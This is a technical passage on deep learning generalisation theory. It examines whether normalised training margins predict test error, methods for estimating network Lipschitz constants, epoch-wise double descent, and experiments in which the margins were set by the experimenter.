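Zhu and colleagues also trained three standard architectures on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Both datasets are harder than CIFAR-10. The table shows whether the large training margins went through a phase transition. Dashes mark pairs outside this comparison.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 channels | yes | – | – |
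| 100 channels | yes | – | – |
| 400 channels | no | yes | – |
| AlexNet | – | yes | yes |
| VGG-16 | – | no | yes |
| ResNet-18 | – | no | yes |

For nine of these ten pairs (all but the 400-channel network on CIFAR-100), they also report whether the training margins predicted test error. The margins did so in the six pairs with a phase transition but not in the three without one.

The number of parameters does not determine whether a network's margins go through a phase transition. The 400-channel network has almost the same number of parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and both data sets contain 50,000 training images of the same size, yet its margins went through a transition only on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, had a transition on Mini-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a network's expressive power has to be judged relative to the difficulty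 of the data, and they propose using the phase transition to do so.

Because the paper has no separate measure of expressive power, "over-expressive" only names the missing transition and doesn't explain it. The correlation between the transition and successful prediction is still useful, because anyone monitoring the margins can check for a transition without test labels. But in the first few epochs all margins grow in the 50-channel network too, so a developer can't yet tell whether a transition will happen.

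The evidence for the pattern also comes from only a handful of networks at one level of label noise. Zhu and colleagues identified the phase transitions and the blocks in the heat maps by eye, without a numerical criterion. The data sets differ in ways other than difficulty, such as the number of classes.

### Why the bound permits this

The inequality behind the first stopping rule adds two terms to the training margin error: a complexity term proportional to R/γ and a small allowance for an unlucky sample. It also holds at every epoch of the 400-channel run, with the same R throughout. Zhu and colleagues write that R blows up when a network is over-expressive, but this can only describe a difference between architectures.

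A true inequality can be too loose to detect overfitting. Suppose the complexity term and the allowance together come to 30 percentage points, and consider two epochs:

| Epoch | Training margin error | Upper limit on test error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 100 | 15% | 45% | 25% |

The upper limit falls by 25 points while test error rises by 5, and the inequality holds both times. To rule out a rise in test error, the limit would have to fall below 20%, but the complexity term and the allowance alone add up to 30%. In real networks, the known estimates of the complexity term are far above 100%, so the inequality does not restrict test error.

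Widening a network cannot decrease R. A 400-channel network can compute the same function as any 50-channel one if the weights of its extra channels are set to zero, which leaves the norm product unchanged. The wide network's class therefore contains every normalised function of the narrow one, so it can fit random signs at least as well. The inequality is never tighter for the wider network, though this argument doesn't show how much looser it becomes.

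### How many functions a Lipschitz limit allows

Dividing a network by its norm product gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever the network's width. The complexity of the class of all such functions is therefore an upper bound on R. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar argument as a possible explanation of why very wide networks generalise. It treats small networks as a family described by their parameters, but large networks with small weights as a subset of the class of functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant. The complexity of that class does not depend on the number of parameters.

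For images, however, the class is very large. Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the training examples lie at different corners of this d-dimensional cube. Any two corners are at least 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function can fit any pattern of the values +½ and −½ on the examples. R is therefore at least ½ even with 2^d examples, one at every corner. If we add more examples, they have to lie closer together, and the possible values shrink with their spacing.

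For inputs of dimension d ≥ 3, the complexity of the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions falls only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR images, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this factor is about 0.9965, so the whole training set reduces the complexity by less than half a percent. For linear functions, the factor is 1/√n, or about 0.0045. Photographs don't fill the cube evenly, and their effective dimension is much lower than 3,072. But even if they varied in only 30 directions, the factor for 1-Lipschitz functions would be about 0.70.

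ReLU networks with a norm product of at most 1 form a smaller class. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that such a network must be linear if it has a single output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through the network, so every layer must preserve its length. ReLU does this only if every unit that affects the output is active, and a network whose units are always active is linear.

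A normalised network therefore cannot compute the absolute value of a single number, although that function has Lipschitz constant 1. In the two-layer network described earlier that computes it, each layer has spectral norm √2, so the norm product is 2 and the normalised network computes only half the absolute value.

To measure the shortfall in higher dimensions, Anil and colleagues trained networks to make their average output differ as much as possible between two probability distributions. They chose the distributions so that the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone with slope 1, which gives a difference of exactly 1. Every weight matrix in the networks had a spectral norm of at most 1.

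| Inputs | Layers | ReLU | Sorting pairs of units | Sorting the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last two columns replace ReLU with activations that sort their inputs. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. ReLU networks reached about half the optimum, and extra depth helped only slightly.

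The gap can be smaller in classification. Anil and colleagues observed a largest slope of about 8 in a ReLU network trained on MNIST with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10. A factor of two on one cone-shaped function also doesn't determine how quickly R falls with more data. For ReLU networks with a bounded norm product, the rate lies somewhere between 1/√n, the rate for linear functions, and n^(−1/d). Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound shows that R can't fall faster than 1/√n.

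The restriction comes from limiting each layer separately, not from ReLU itself. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) constructs ReLU residual networks that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

### Gradient descent increases the margin on any labels

There is also reason to expect some normalised margins to grow late in training, whether or not test error falls. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result for linear classifiers to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its scores by c^k for some fixed k. A ReLU network with k layers and no biases is homogeneous, because each layer contributes one factor of c.

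Their normalised margin is the smallest margin of any training example divided by ρ^k, where ρ is the length of the vector of all the weights. It can fall for short periods, so they work with a smoothed version. In the simplest case, with two classes, the loss is the sum of e^(−margin) over all examples, and the smoothed margin is

ln(1/loss) / ρ^k.

For two examples with margins 3 and 5, ln(1/loss) is about 2.87, slightly less than the smallest margin. With n examples the difference is at most ln n, which becomes negligible when divided by ρ^k as the weights grow.

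Once the loss is below 1, every training example is correctly classified. Lyu and Li prove that from then on the smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow lengthens the weight vector and changes its direction. The lengthening alone makes ln(1/loss) grow at least as fast, in relative terms, as ρ^k. Any change in direction lowers the loss further and so increases the ratio of ln(1/loss) to ρ^k, which is the smoothed margin. If ln ρ grows at rate g and the direction changes at speed v, the logarithm of the smoothed margin grows at a rate of at least k · v²/g.

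The theorem's conditions do not involve the test data or require the labels to be correct, so a network that has memorised random labels meets them just as one that has learned true labels does. Its smoothed margin also never falls, although its test error stays at chance. An increase in the smallest margin during training is therefore not evidence that test error is improving.

On MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and about 0.0012 when Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The margin also grew in a network with biases, to which the theorem does not apply. Longer training made the networks more robust to small changes in both training and test images, so larger margins had some benefit on new data, although the theorem gives no guarantee about test error.

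The theorem does not fully explain the 400-channel network. It describes the smallest margin, not the large margins involved in the phase transition, and it applies only once the network makes no training errors. It is also compatible with the phase transition in the 50-channel network, because the smallest margin can grow while the large ones shrink. The choice of divisor matters less, since Lyu and Li prove a similar result for the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which is closer to the norm product.

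### Two minima of the test error

In at least one plot, the 400-channel network's margins did not improve continuously. In the run where test error had two local minima, the quantile margin at q = 0.95 had two peaks, which located both minima. The margin must have shrunk after the first peak, so the large margins went through at least a temporary phase transition. Zhu and colleagues present this same architecture, with the same share of permuted labels on the same images, as their main example of failure.

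The two findings can both be true, because a measure can turn at the right epochs and still have a low rank correlation with test error. These invented numbers illustrate it:

| Epoch | Test error | Quantile margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 4 |
| 30 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 25% | 10 |
| 100 | 26% | 5 |

The quantile margin peaks at epochs 10 and 60, where test error has its local minima. But Spearman's ρ between test error and the inverse quantile margin is only −0.1, because the margins tend to grow over the whole run while test error does not fall with them. Choosing the network with the largest quantile margin would select epoch 60, with 25% test error, over epoch 10, with 20%.

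Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels permuted. The quantile margin at q = 0.95 located both minima of the test error, but it was larger at the later minimum, even though the test error was lower at the earlier one. The whole distribution of training margins had improved between the two minima.

A year after these plots first appeared, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, described a general pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. They called it epoch-wise double descent, and found it in ResNet-18s and five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, but not with the original labels. Test error fell a second time only in larger networks. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data, it fell and then rose.

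This resembles the difference between the 50-channel and 400-channel networks. However, two minima are not proof of the same cause, because a scheduled cut in the learning rate can also lower test error a second time. Nakkiran and colleagues ruled this out for their ResNets by using a constant learning rate.

If the training margins are larger at the later minimum, choosing the largest margin is correct only if the later minimum is also lower. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases where it was lower with 10% label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) suggests, based on a simplified model, that this depends on the amount of noise, because at higher noise levels the second descent ends no lower than the first. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for which the earlier minimum was lower even with 10% noise.

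Nakkiran and colleagues explain double descent using the number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no errors. This number grows with training time, and test error peaks when it is close to the size of the training set. They point out that Rademacher complexity cannot explain this, because it does not depend on the training procedure. The same objection applies to the normalised margin bound, because its R is the same at the earlier minimum in test error, the peak and the later minimum.

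Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give a different explanation, in which parts of a network learn at different speeds. Their simplest example is a linear model with two features that initially contribute equally to the error. With the same step size for both, gradient descent halves one feature's contribution in about 7 steps and the other's in about 308. Each feature also picks up more noise as training continues, so its contribution falls and then rises. The two contributions reach their minima at different times, so their sum can have two minima.

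They tested the idea on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Its last layer learned faster than its convolutional layers. Using a smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In a ResNet-18, smaller steps for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. The number of minima in the test error therefore depends partly on step sizes, as well as on how expressive the network is for its data.

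*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also describes two stages. In the first, test accuracy falls and the features the network computes from its inputs get worse. In the second, the noisy labels dominate the updates to the layer that takes those features as input. Neither the double descent nor the signs of these stages appeared when the labels were clean.

A network's sensitivity to its inputs can follow the same pattern as test error. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured this sensitivity as a slope in convolutional networks trained with 20% label noise. In networks wide enough to fit the training data, both the slope and the test error showed double descent over the epochs. A rise and fall in the slope would help explain why a normalised margin dips between the two minima.

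Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found a similar pattern when they varied network width. Test error peaked near the smallest width that could fit all the training labels, then fell in wider networks. The average slope at the training images and the norm product peaked near the same width. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also reported double descent in upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The norm product can therefore be informative about test error when width varies, even though normalised margins failed to track test error over the epochs of a wide network.

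## Whether a closer Lipschitz estimate restores the prediction

Zhu and colleagues divided the 400-channel network's margins by an ℓ1-based bound, which can overstate the norm product by many orders of magnitude. The phase transition might therefore be missing because of this bound rather than the network. To check this, they also estimated the norm product by power iteration, which comes much closer to each layer's spectral norm.

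### Two estimates of the norm product

Apart from the number of channels, the set-up was the same as before. The two estimates had these orders of magnitude:

| Channels | ℓ1-based estimate | Power iteration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹⁷ | 10³ | 10¹⁴ |
| 400 | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10¹⁶ |
| 900 | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the closer estimate may extend the range of widths in which a phase transition appears. But if the network gets wider still, the transition disappears again and the margins stop predicting test error. The plots show margins for 50, 100 and 400 channels with the ℓ1-based divisor and for 200, 600 and 900 channels with power iteration, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the two estimates at the same width.

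The difference depends on how much the divisor grows during training, not on the size of the overstatement, because a constant factor in the divisor cancels when margins are compared between epochs. Suppose a large raw margin grows 1.5-fold between two epochs. If one estimate of the norm product grows 1.3-fold over the same period, the normalised margin rises by 15%, since 1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15. If another estimate for the same network grows 1.8-fold, the normalised margin falls by 17%, and only this second estimate produces a phase transition.

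According to Zhu and colleagues, power iteration gives a faster-growing estimate, and large margins usually grow more slowly than small ones. Dividing by a fast-growing estimate therefore makes large margins decline before small ones do. In the example, a small margin that grows 2.5-fold still increases by 39% after division by the second estimate.

If a network is called "over-expressive" because its large normalised margins never shrink, the label depends partly on how the experimenter estimated the norms, which makes the label less informative about the network.

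A new phase transition is also not enough to show that an estimate is better. Squaring the first estimate makes it grow 1.69-fold, so the large margin now falls by 11%, but the square is useless as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. A transition is informative only if it occurs at about the epoch when test error starts to rise.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Power iteration removes most of the error in each layer's norm, but multiplying the norms still overstates the network's Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two weight matrices. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every such network.

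The network with two hidden units was easy because it had only three linear pieces to compare. A network with 50 hidden units can have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns of active and inactive units, each with its own linear piece. A grid search over the inputs works only for networks with up to about five inputs.

Scaman and Virmaux also estimated how much the product of layer norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant because of misalignment between layers. The product is exact only if each activation layer maps the most-stretched output direction of one matrix to the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. ReLU can do little to align these directions, because it only keeps each coordinate or sets it to zero.

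Suppose these two directions, u and v, are independent random vectors of length 1 with n coordinates. The sum of the products uᵢvᵢ is largest when ReLU keeps only the coordinates where the product is positive. On average |uᵢvᵢ| is about 2/(πn), and half the products are positive, so their sum is about 1/π. If each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, the norm product is then too large by a factor of π for each activation layer, or π⁴ ≈ 97 for five weight matrices. In trained networks the directions are not independent and the other singular values matter too, so Scaman and Virmaux treat π per layer as the most one can hope to gain in this way.

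For margins, even a factor of 97 would cancel if it stayed constant. But training changes the directions as well as the norms, so the factor can change from epoch to epoch.

### Upper bounds that treat layers together

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a closer upper bound by using more information about the activations. If a ReLU unit's values for two inputs differ by a before the ReLU and by b after it, then b lies between 0 and a, because ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so b · (a − b) ≥ 0. The norm product uses only the weaker fact that ReLU does not increase the norm of a layer's vector of differences, which would still hold if ReLU could rotate that vector in any direction.

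The method has three steps:

1. Multiply each unit's inequality by a weight λ ≥ 0 and add them up. The sum S is never negative.
2. Look for weights and a number L such that L² · ‖u − v‖² − ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≥ S for all possible values of the differences, including values that no real pair of inputs produces.
3. Since S ≥ 0, any such L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Find the smallest one.

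The condition in step 2 holds exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. When the network's weights are fixed, minimising L under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve to the global optimum.

On the small network, whose norm product is 4, the best choice of λ reduces the condition to 8/L² + 2/L² ≤ 1, so the bound is √10, which equals the true constant. A version that needs less computation uses the same λ for all units in a layer and gives about 3.50. The original paper also had a version with more freedom than one λ per unit, but later work found counterexamples to it.

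LipSDP becomes slow in deep networks because it handles all layers in one matrix. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the problem into a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer. Each layer passes on a matrix describing an ellipsoid that contains the difference between the layer's outputs for any two inputs at distance 1. The norm product passes on only the radius of a sphere.

In the small network, the first layer's true ellipse has half-axes of 2 and 1. The norm product replaces it with a circle of radius 2. ECLipsE-Fast, which uses a formula instead of an optimisation, gives half-axes of 2 and about 1.51. The second layer stretches only along the diagonal (1, −1), and for half-axes of 2 and r the bound is √2 · √(4 + r²). This is 4 for the circle, about 3.55 for ECLipsE-Fast and √10 for the true ellipse. The slower ECLipsE algorithm optimises λ for each unit and also gives √10 here.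 In deeper networks it can be slightly looser than LipSDP, because it fixes each layer's λ before processing later layers.

For a network with n hidden layers of m units each, Xu and Sivaranjani give the required computation as order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two methods.

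Users of LipSDP can save time by splitting a deep network into pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, but this makes the overall bound less accurate. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) prove that with one layer per piece, the separate problems return the layers' spectral norms, so LipSDP no longer improves on the product of those norms.

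These methods are still mostly limited to fully connected networks. ECLipsE can be applied to a convolutional layer written as a large matrix, but Xu and Sivaranjani leave efficient versions for convolutional and residual networks to later work.

A follow-up, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), restricts the inputs to a ball around one point, where many units have a narrower range of slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer. The norm product was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the network's derivative at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. For small enough balls, the guaranteed upper bound came close to 0.0015. One global constant can therefore describe the network poorly around a particular input. This doesn't show that the norm product is wrong by a factor of 10¹³, since the network may be much steeper elsewhere.

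### Exact local values and lower bounds

For ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can find the exact Lipschitz constant within a chosen region. LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses a 0-1 variable to represent whether each ReLU unit is active, and a solver searches for the steepest combination of active and inactive units that some input in the region can produce. LipMIP measures distances by the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate differences instead of the Euclidean distance. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of units that can switch on or off. Khromov and Singh remark that tighter estimates in general restrict studies to small data sets such as MNIST, or at most CIFAR-10.

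Lower bounds can be computed for much larger networks. The matrix of derivatives of the scores at an input gives the local stretching factors. Its spectral norm, the largest of these factors, cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, so the largest such norm over a sample of inputs is a lower bound. To check their constants for activation functions, Luo and colleagues used a variant that searches for steep inputs by gradient ascent instead of relying on a fixed sample.

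Sampling takes little compute per image, but a lot for a whole data set. Khromov and Singh calculate that a full pass over ImageNet would require about 1.2 million derivative matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For one checkpoint, this would take almost as much compute as a full ResNet-50 training run. They instead used 200,000 images for the ResNet-50 and 50,000 for a vision transformer, for which the norm product does not exist.

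CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, is designed to correct for the inputs that a sample misses. It draws batches of random points near an example, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest possible norm. It takes about as much computation as the sampled gradients require, and it works on any network whose gradients can be computed. But the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

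| Method | Result | Reported size and time |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, one λ per unit | upper bound | did not finish 30 layers of 80 units in 15 minutes |
| ECLipsE | upper bound | did not finish 50 layers of 300 units in 30 minutes |
| ECLipsE-Fast | upper bound | 50 layers of 1,000 units in 15.63 seconds |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | upper bound near one input | 60 layers of 120 units within an hour |
| Sampled gradients | lower bound | ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet |

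The four upper-bound results are for networks with random weights. On trained three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units, LipSDP and both ECLipsE algorithms gave very similar bounds.

### How the constant changes during training

To find where the true Lipschitz constant lies between the lower and upper bounds, Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with two inputs and three classes. With so few inputs, they could measure the slope at a million points across the whole region, and the steepest was 144.2. The training examples alone gave a lower bound of 135.8, while the norm product gave an upper bound of 389.1. The lower bound was close because the function is steepest near the decision boundaries, where the training examples lie.

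In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap between the norm product and the lower bound grew to about 40 orders of magnitude. The norm product was already about 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh also searched for inputs where a ResNet-18 has a steeper slope, by mixing the 1,000 images with the largest slopes. Over a million such mixtures, the distribution of slopes moved upwards by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the slope is not much steeper at inputs that resemble the data, but it cannot rule out a much steeper region far from the data.

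For normalised margins, the growth of these bounds matters more than their distance from each other. Khromov and Singh trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small data set in which each input is a list of 40 numbers. The bounds grew by these factors between initialisation and the end of training:

| Hidden units | Lower bound | Norm product |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

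In the narrow network, the two bounds grew almost equally, so it would hardly matter which one divides the margins. In the wide network, the lower bound grew four times as much as the norm product, so dividing by the lower bound would reduce the total growth of the normalised margins by a factor of four. A closer estimate would therefore matter most in wide networks, where the margins fail to predict test error.

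The figures do not show that a closer Lipschitz estimate would make the prediction work. They cover all of training, and most of the extra growth might come before or long after the epoch when a network starts to overfit. Even the lower bound grew less in the wide network than in the narrow one.

Two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant can also grow at different rates. In one run with a network of this type, the steepest sampled gradient rose from 7.97 at epoch 5,000 to 19.39 at epoch 50,000, a factor of 2.4. The largest stretching factor between pairs of training examples, another lower bound, rose from 5.59 to 8.84, a factor of 1.6. A raw margin that doubled over that period would fall by 18% when divided by the first bound but rise by 26% when divided by the second.

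Rescaling the scores cannot be the only cause of this growth. Cross-entropy rewards ever larger scores, but the Lipschitz bounds also increased when Khromov and Singh trained with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets.

In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the lower bound rose with the share of shuffled labels until the network could no longer fit them. It then fell, because a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by giving nearly the same output everywhere. Very wide networks fitted random labels with a smaller Lipschitz constant than networks with fewer parameters. This may partly explain how the 400-channel network could fit its wrong labels without lowering its large normalised margins. If so, this obstacle to predicting generalisation would remain even with a perfect Lipschitz estimate.

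### Normalisation layers

The networks of Zhu and colleagues contain batch normalisation, and two recent papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about its effect on the Lipschitz constant. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, argues that normalisation layers can reduce the constant exponentially as their number grows. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

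Than treats each channel's variance σ² as a fixed number, as it is when a trained network uses its running averages. Batch normalisation then multiplies the channel by 1/√(σ² + ε), which is small when the variance is large. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the product of the weight norms was about 10⁵⁰, and the 20 normalisation layers contributed a factor of about 10⁻²⁵.

This reduction is in an upper bound, and multiplying the two figures still leaves 10²⁵. Much of it may just cancel an earlier inflation of the bound, because large weights produce large variances. The analysis also leaves out the learned factor by which batch normalisation then multiplies each channel, which can reverse the reduction. Folding the whole operation into the kernel, as Zhu and colleagues do, accounts for both the cancellation and the learned factor.

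Soleymani and colleagues instead recompute the scale from the current batch. Their network takes the entire batch as input, so changing one example can affect the outputs for all the others. They show that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when every weight matrix preserves lengths, which keeps the product of the matrices' norms at 1 for any depth. The result holds without activation functions, and they extend it to ReLU.

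A batch of two examples with two features shows how this happens. Let the first example be (1, 1) and the second (d, −d), where d is tiny. Each layer rotates both examples by 30 degrees, then divides each feature by its length over the batch, without first subtracting the mean (as in Soleymani and colleagues' main proof). The rotation turns the first example into about (1.37, 0.37) and the second into (0.37d, −1.37d), up to the order and signs of the features. After the division, the first example is again close to (1, 1), but the second is about (0.27d, −3.73d), so the difference between its two features has doubled from 2d to 4d.

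The difference keeps doubling in later layers as long as it is small, but a second example at exactly (0, 0) stays there. The distance between two batches that differ only by a tiny d can therefore grow by a factor of about a billion in 30 layers.

The two results are compatible because the growth comes from dividing by 0.37. Normalisation shrinks differences in directions where the batch varies a lot and enlarges them where it varies little. Than assumes large variances, while the construction of Soleymani and colleagues has a feature with small variance in each layer. Their construction is also a worst case, with deliberately chosen weights. However, in their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that added new directions to an image reduced accuracy and margins much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions.

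In a network with normalisation layers, it is therefore not safe to divide margins by the norms of the weight matrices alone. In the two-example batch, those norms would not change however sensitive the network became.

### Repeating the margin experiment

In their comparison, Zhu and colleagues went no further than power iteration, which still gives a product of norms, and left a more careful treatment of the Lipschitz constant to later work. The two ECLipsE papers measure the tightness and speed of their bounds, and the second also compares the bounds with robustness to attacks. Khromov and Singh compare their bounds with test loss across widths and noise levels. None of these studies tracks normalised margins through training to see whether they reverse direction when test error does.

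ECLipsE-Fast is probably too slow for the 400-channel network, which matters most. It takes 15.63 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units, or about 0.31 seconds per layer. Written out as a matrix, the first layer of the 50-channel network has 16 × 16 × 50 = 12,800 outputs. If the time grows with the cube of the width, that layer would take roughly 11 minutes per epoch. With 400 channels, the layer has 102,400 outputs and would take about four days per epoch.

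Sampled gradients would take much less computation. A network with ten scores needs ten backward passes per image. Using all 50,000 training images would therefore take ten times as many backward passes as one epoch of training, while a sample of 2,000 would take fewer than half as many as an epoch.

Neither estimate is certain to improve the theoretical bound. Dividing by the true constant gives larger normalised margins but also a larger class of normalised networks, whose Rademacher complexity R is at least as high. The bound depends on R/γ, which may not shrink if R rises along with the useful values of γ. The theorem does not apply with sampled gradients, because they give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and dividing by a lower bound does not guarantee that the normalised network stretches distances by at most 1.

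## Networks whose normalised margins were set by the experimenter

A closer Lipschitz estimate may help normalised margins track test error, but it cannot show that larger margins cause lower test error. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on random labels, the labels led to both smaller normalised margins and chance-level accuracy. The two would have been correlated even if the margins had no effect on accuracy. Training time can also produce a correlation within a single run, because margins and test error both change from epoch to epoch. An experimenter has to set the margins and check whether test error changes to test whether one affects the other.

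In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the normalised margins of networks, mostly small fully connected ReLU ones. They found that test accuracy was unrelated to the margins in some cases and followed them closely in others.

### Choosing the margin before training

Their recipe has three steps:

1. Rescale every input to length √d, where d is the number of values in it. A 28 × 28 image then has length 28.
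2. Choose a target margin α and train with a squared loss, which adds up the squared differences between the network's scores and the desired ones. The desired score is α for the correct class and 0 for every other class.
3. After each update, rescale every weight matrix so that its Frobenius norm is √h, where h is the number of units in that layer.

If the loss reaches zero, every training example has a margin of exactly α. Cross-entropy would not fix the margins this way, because increasing a margin always lowers the loss.

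The Frobenius-normalised margin is the margin multiplied by √d divided by the length of the input, and by √h/F for each layer, where F is the layer's Frobenius norm. Steps 1 and 3 set all these factors to 1, so α is also the normalised margin.

The recipe controls spectral complexity only loosely. A layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 units gets a Frobenius norm of about 71. Its spectral norm can be anywhere from 1, if all its singular values are equal, to about 71, if only one of them is nonzero.

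### Random labels with the larger margins

Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks with 5,000 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images, with either true or random labels. They then divided the margins by the spectral complexity, using the initial weights as reference matrices.

| Weight constraint | Labels | Target margin | Test accuracy | Spectrally normalised margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
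| none | true | 1 | 81% | larger |
| none | random | 10 | 8.3% | smaller |
| Frobenius | true | 1 | 81% | smaller |
| Frobenius | random | 100 | 10% | larger |

(For the first network, the paper's appendix gives 88% instead of 81%.)

The unconstrained networks reproduce the 2017 result. The random-label network had smaller normalised margins even though its target was ten times as high. If both networks came close to their targets, its spectral complexity must have been more than ten times as large. With the constraint, the random-label network's target was 100 times as high, and the difference in complexity was too small to offset this, so its normalised margins were larger.

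The target, the constraint, the optimiser and the final training accuracy all changed between the two pairs. Training accuracy was about 95% without the constraint and 100% with it. We therefore can't tell which change reversed the order, but one case is enough to show that larger spectrally normalised margins do not guarantee better test accuracy.

The comparison is also uneven because the two networks had different targets. The network trained on true labels had a target of 1, so its training did not push it towards a larger margin. It might have reached a larger margin than the other network if both targets had been 100.

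### Twin networks

Another experiment compared two two-layer networks trained to the same target margin on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images. One of them also had to fit an "attack set" of 1,000 further images with random labels, again with the same target margin. The two networks had nearly the same distribution of Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 shared images, but test accuracy was 81% without the attack set and 35% with it.

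Training on 1,000 random labels damages a network, as expected, but the damage doesn't show in the margins on the 500 correct images. Farhang and colleagues kept the wrong labels and set the margins themselves, whereas Liao and colleagues, who found that normalised training loss did track test loss, switched from corrupted to correct labels during training and let the margins settle freely.

A third experiment removed the difference in training data. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network correctly classified five MNIST images of zeros and ones. They then trained a second network of the same architecture until its outputs on those five images matched the first network's. They made 1,000 such pairs at each of several widths. At some widths the average test accuracies of the sampled and trained networks differed significantly, although their normalised margins were practically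 identical. The same happened with convolutional networks that distinguished dogs from ships in CIFAR-10.

The training sets had to be tiny because random sampling is inefficient. A classifier that guesses binary labels by coin toss gets all five right once in 32 attempts on average, but all 50 right only once in about 10¹⁵.

### What the counterexamples contradict

None of these results contradicts the 2017 theorem, which gives an upper limit on test error. Every classifier has an error of 90% on new examples with random labels, so a valid limit for the network trained on random labels must be at least 90%. In the constrained pair, the network trained on true labels had smaller normalised margins, so its limit is even higher, and both limits are correct but uninformative.

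The results do count against using this limit to rank networks. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the limit is lower for a network if, at every threshold, a smaller share of its margins falls below that threshold. But in the constrained pair, the network with the larger margins had the higher test error.

The attack set also shows a limitation of any bound that must hold for all networks at once. Such a bound covers the attacked network, whose test error is 65%, even when we compute it from the 500 correct images alone. If it uses only the Frobenius-normalised margins on those images, it must therefore be at least about 65% for both twins, barring an unlucky sample, although the other twin's test error is only 19%. A bound could avoid this by using other properties of the weights or the training procedure. Spectral complexity is one candidate, because the twins were matched only on Frobenius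 norms.

### Large margins and the largest possible margin

The size of a margin may matter less than how close it is to the largest margin possible on the data. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved this for a linear classifier and a two-layer network on artificial data. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, every classifier close to the maximum margin has almost no test error, but one with half the maximum margin may fail completely.

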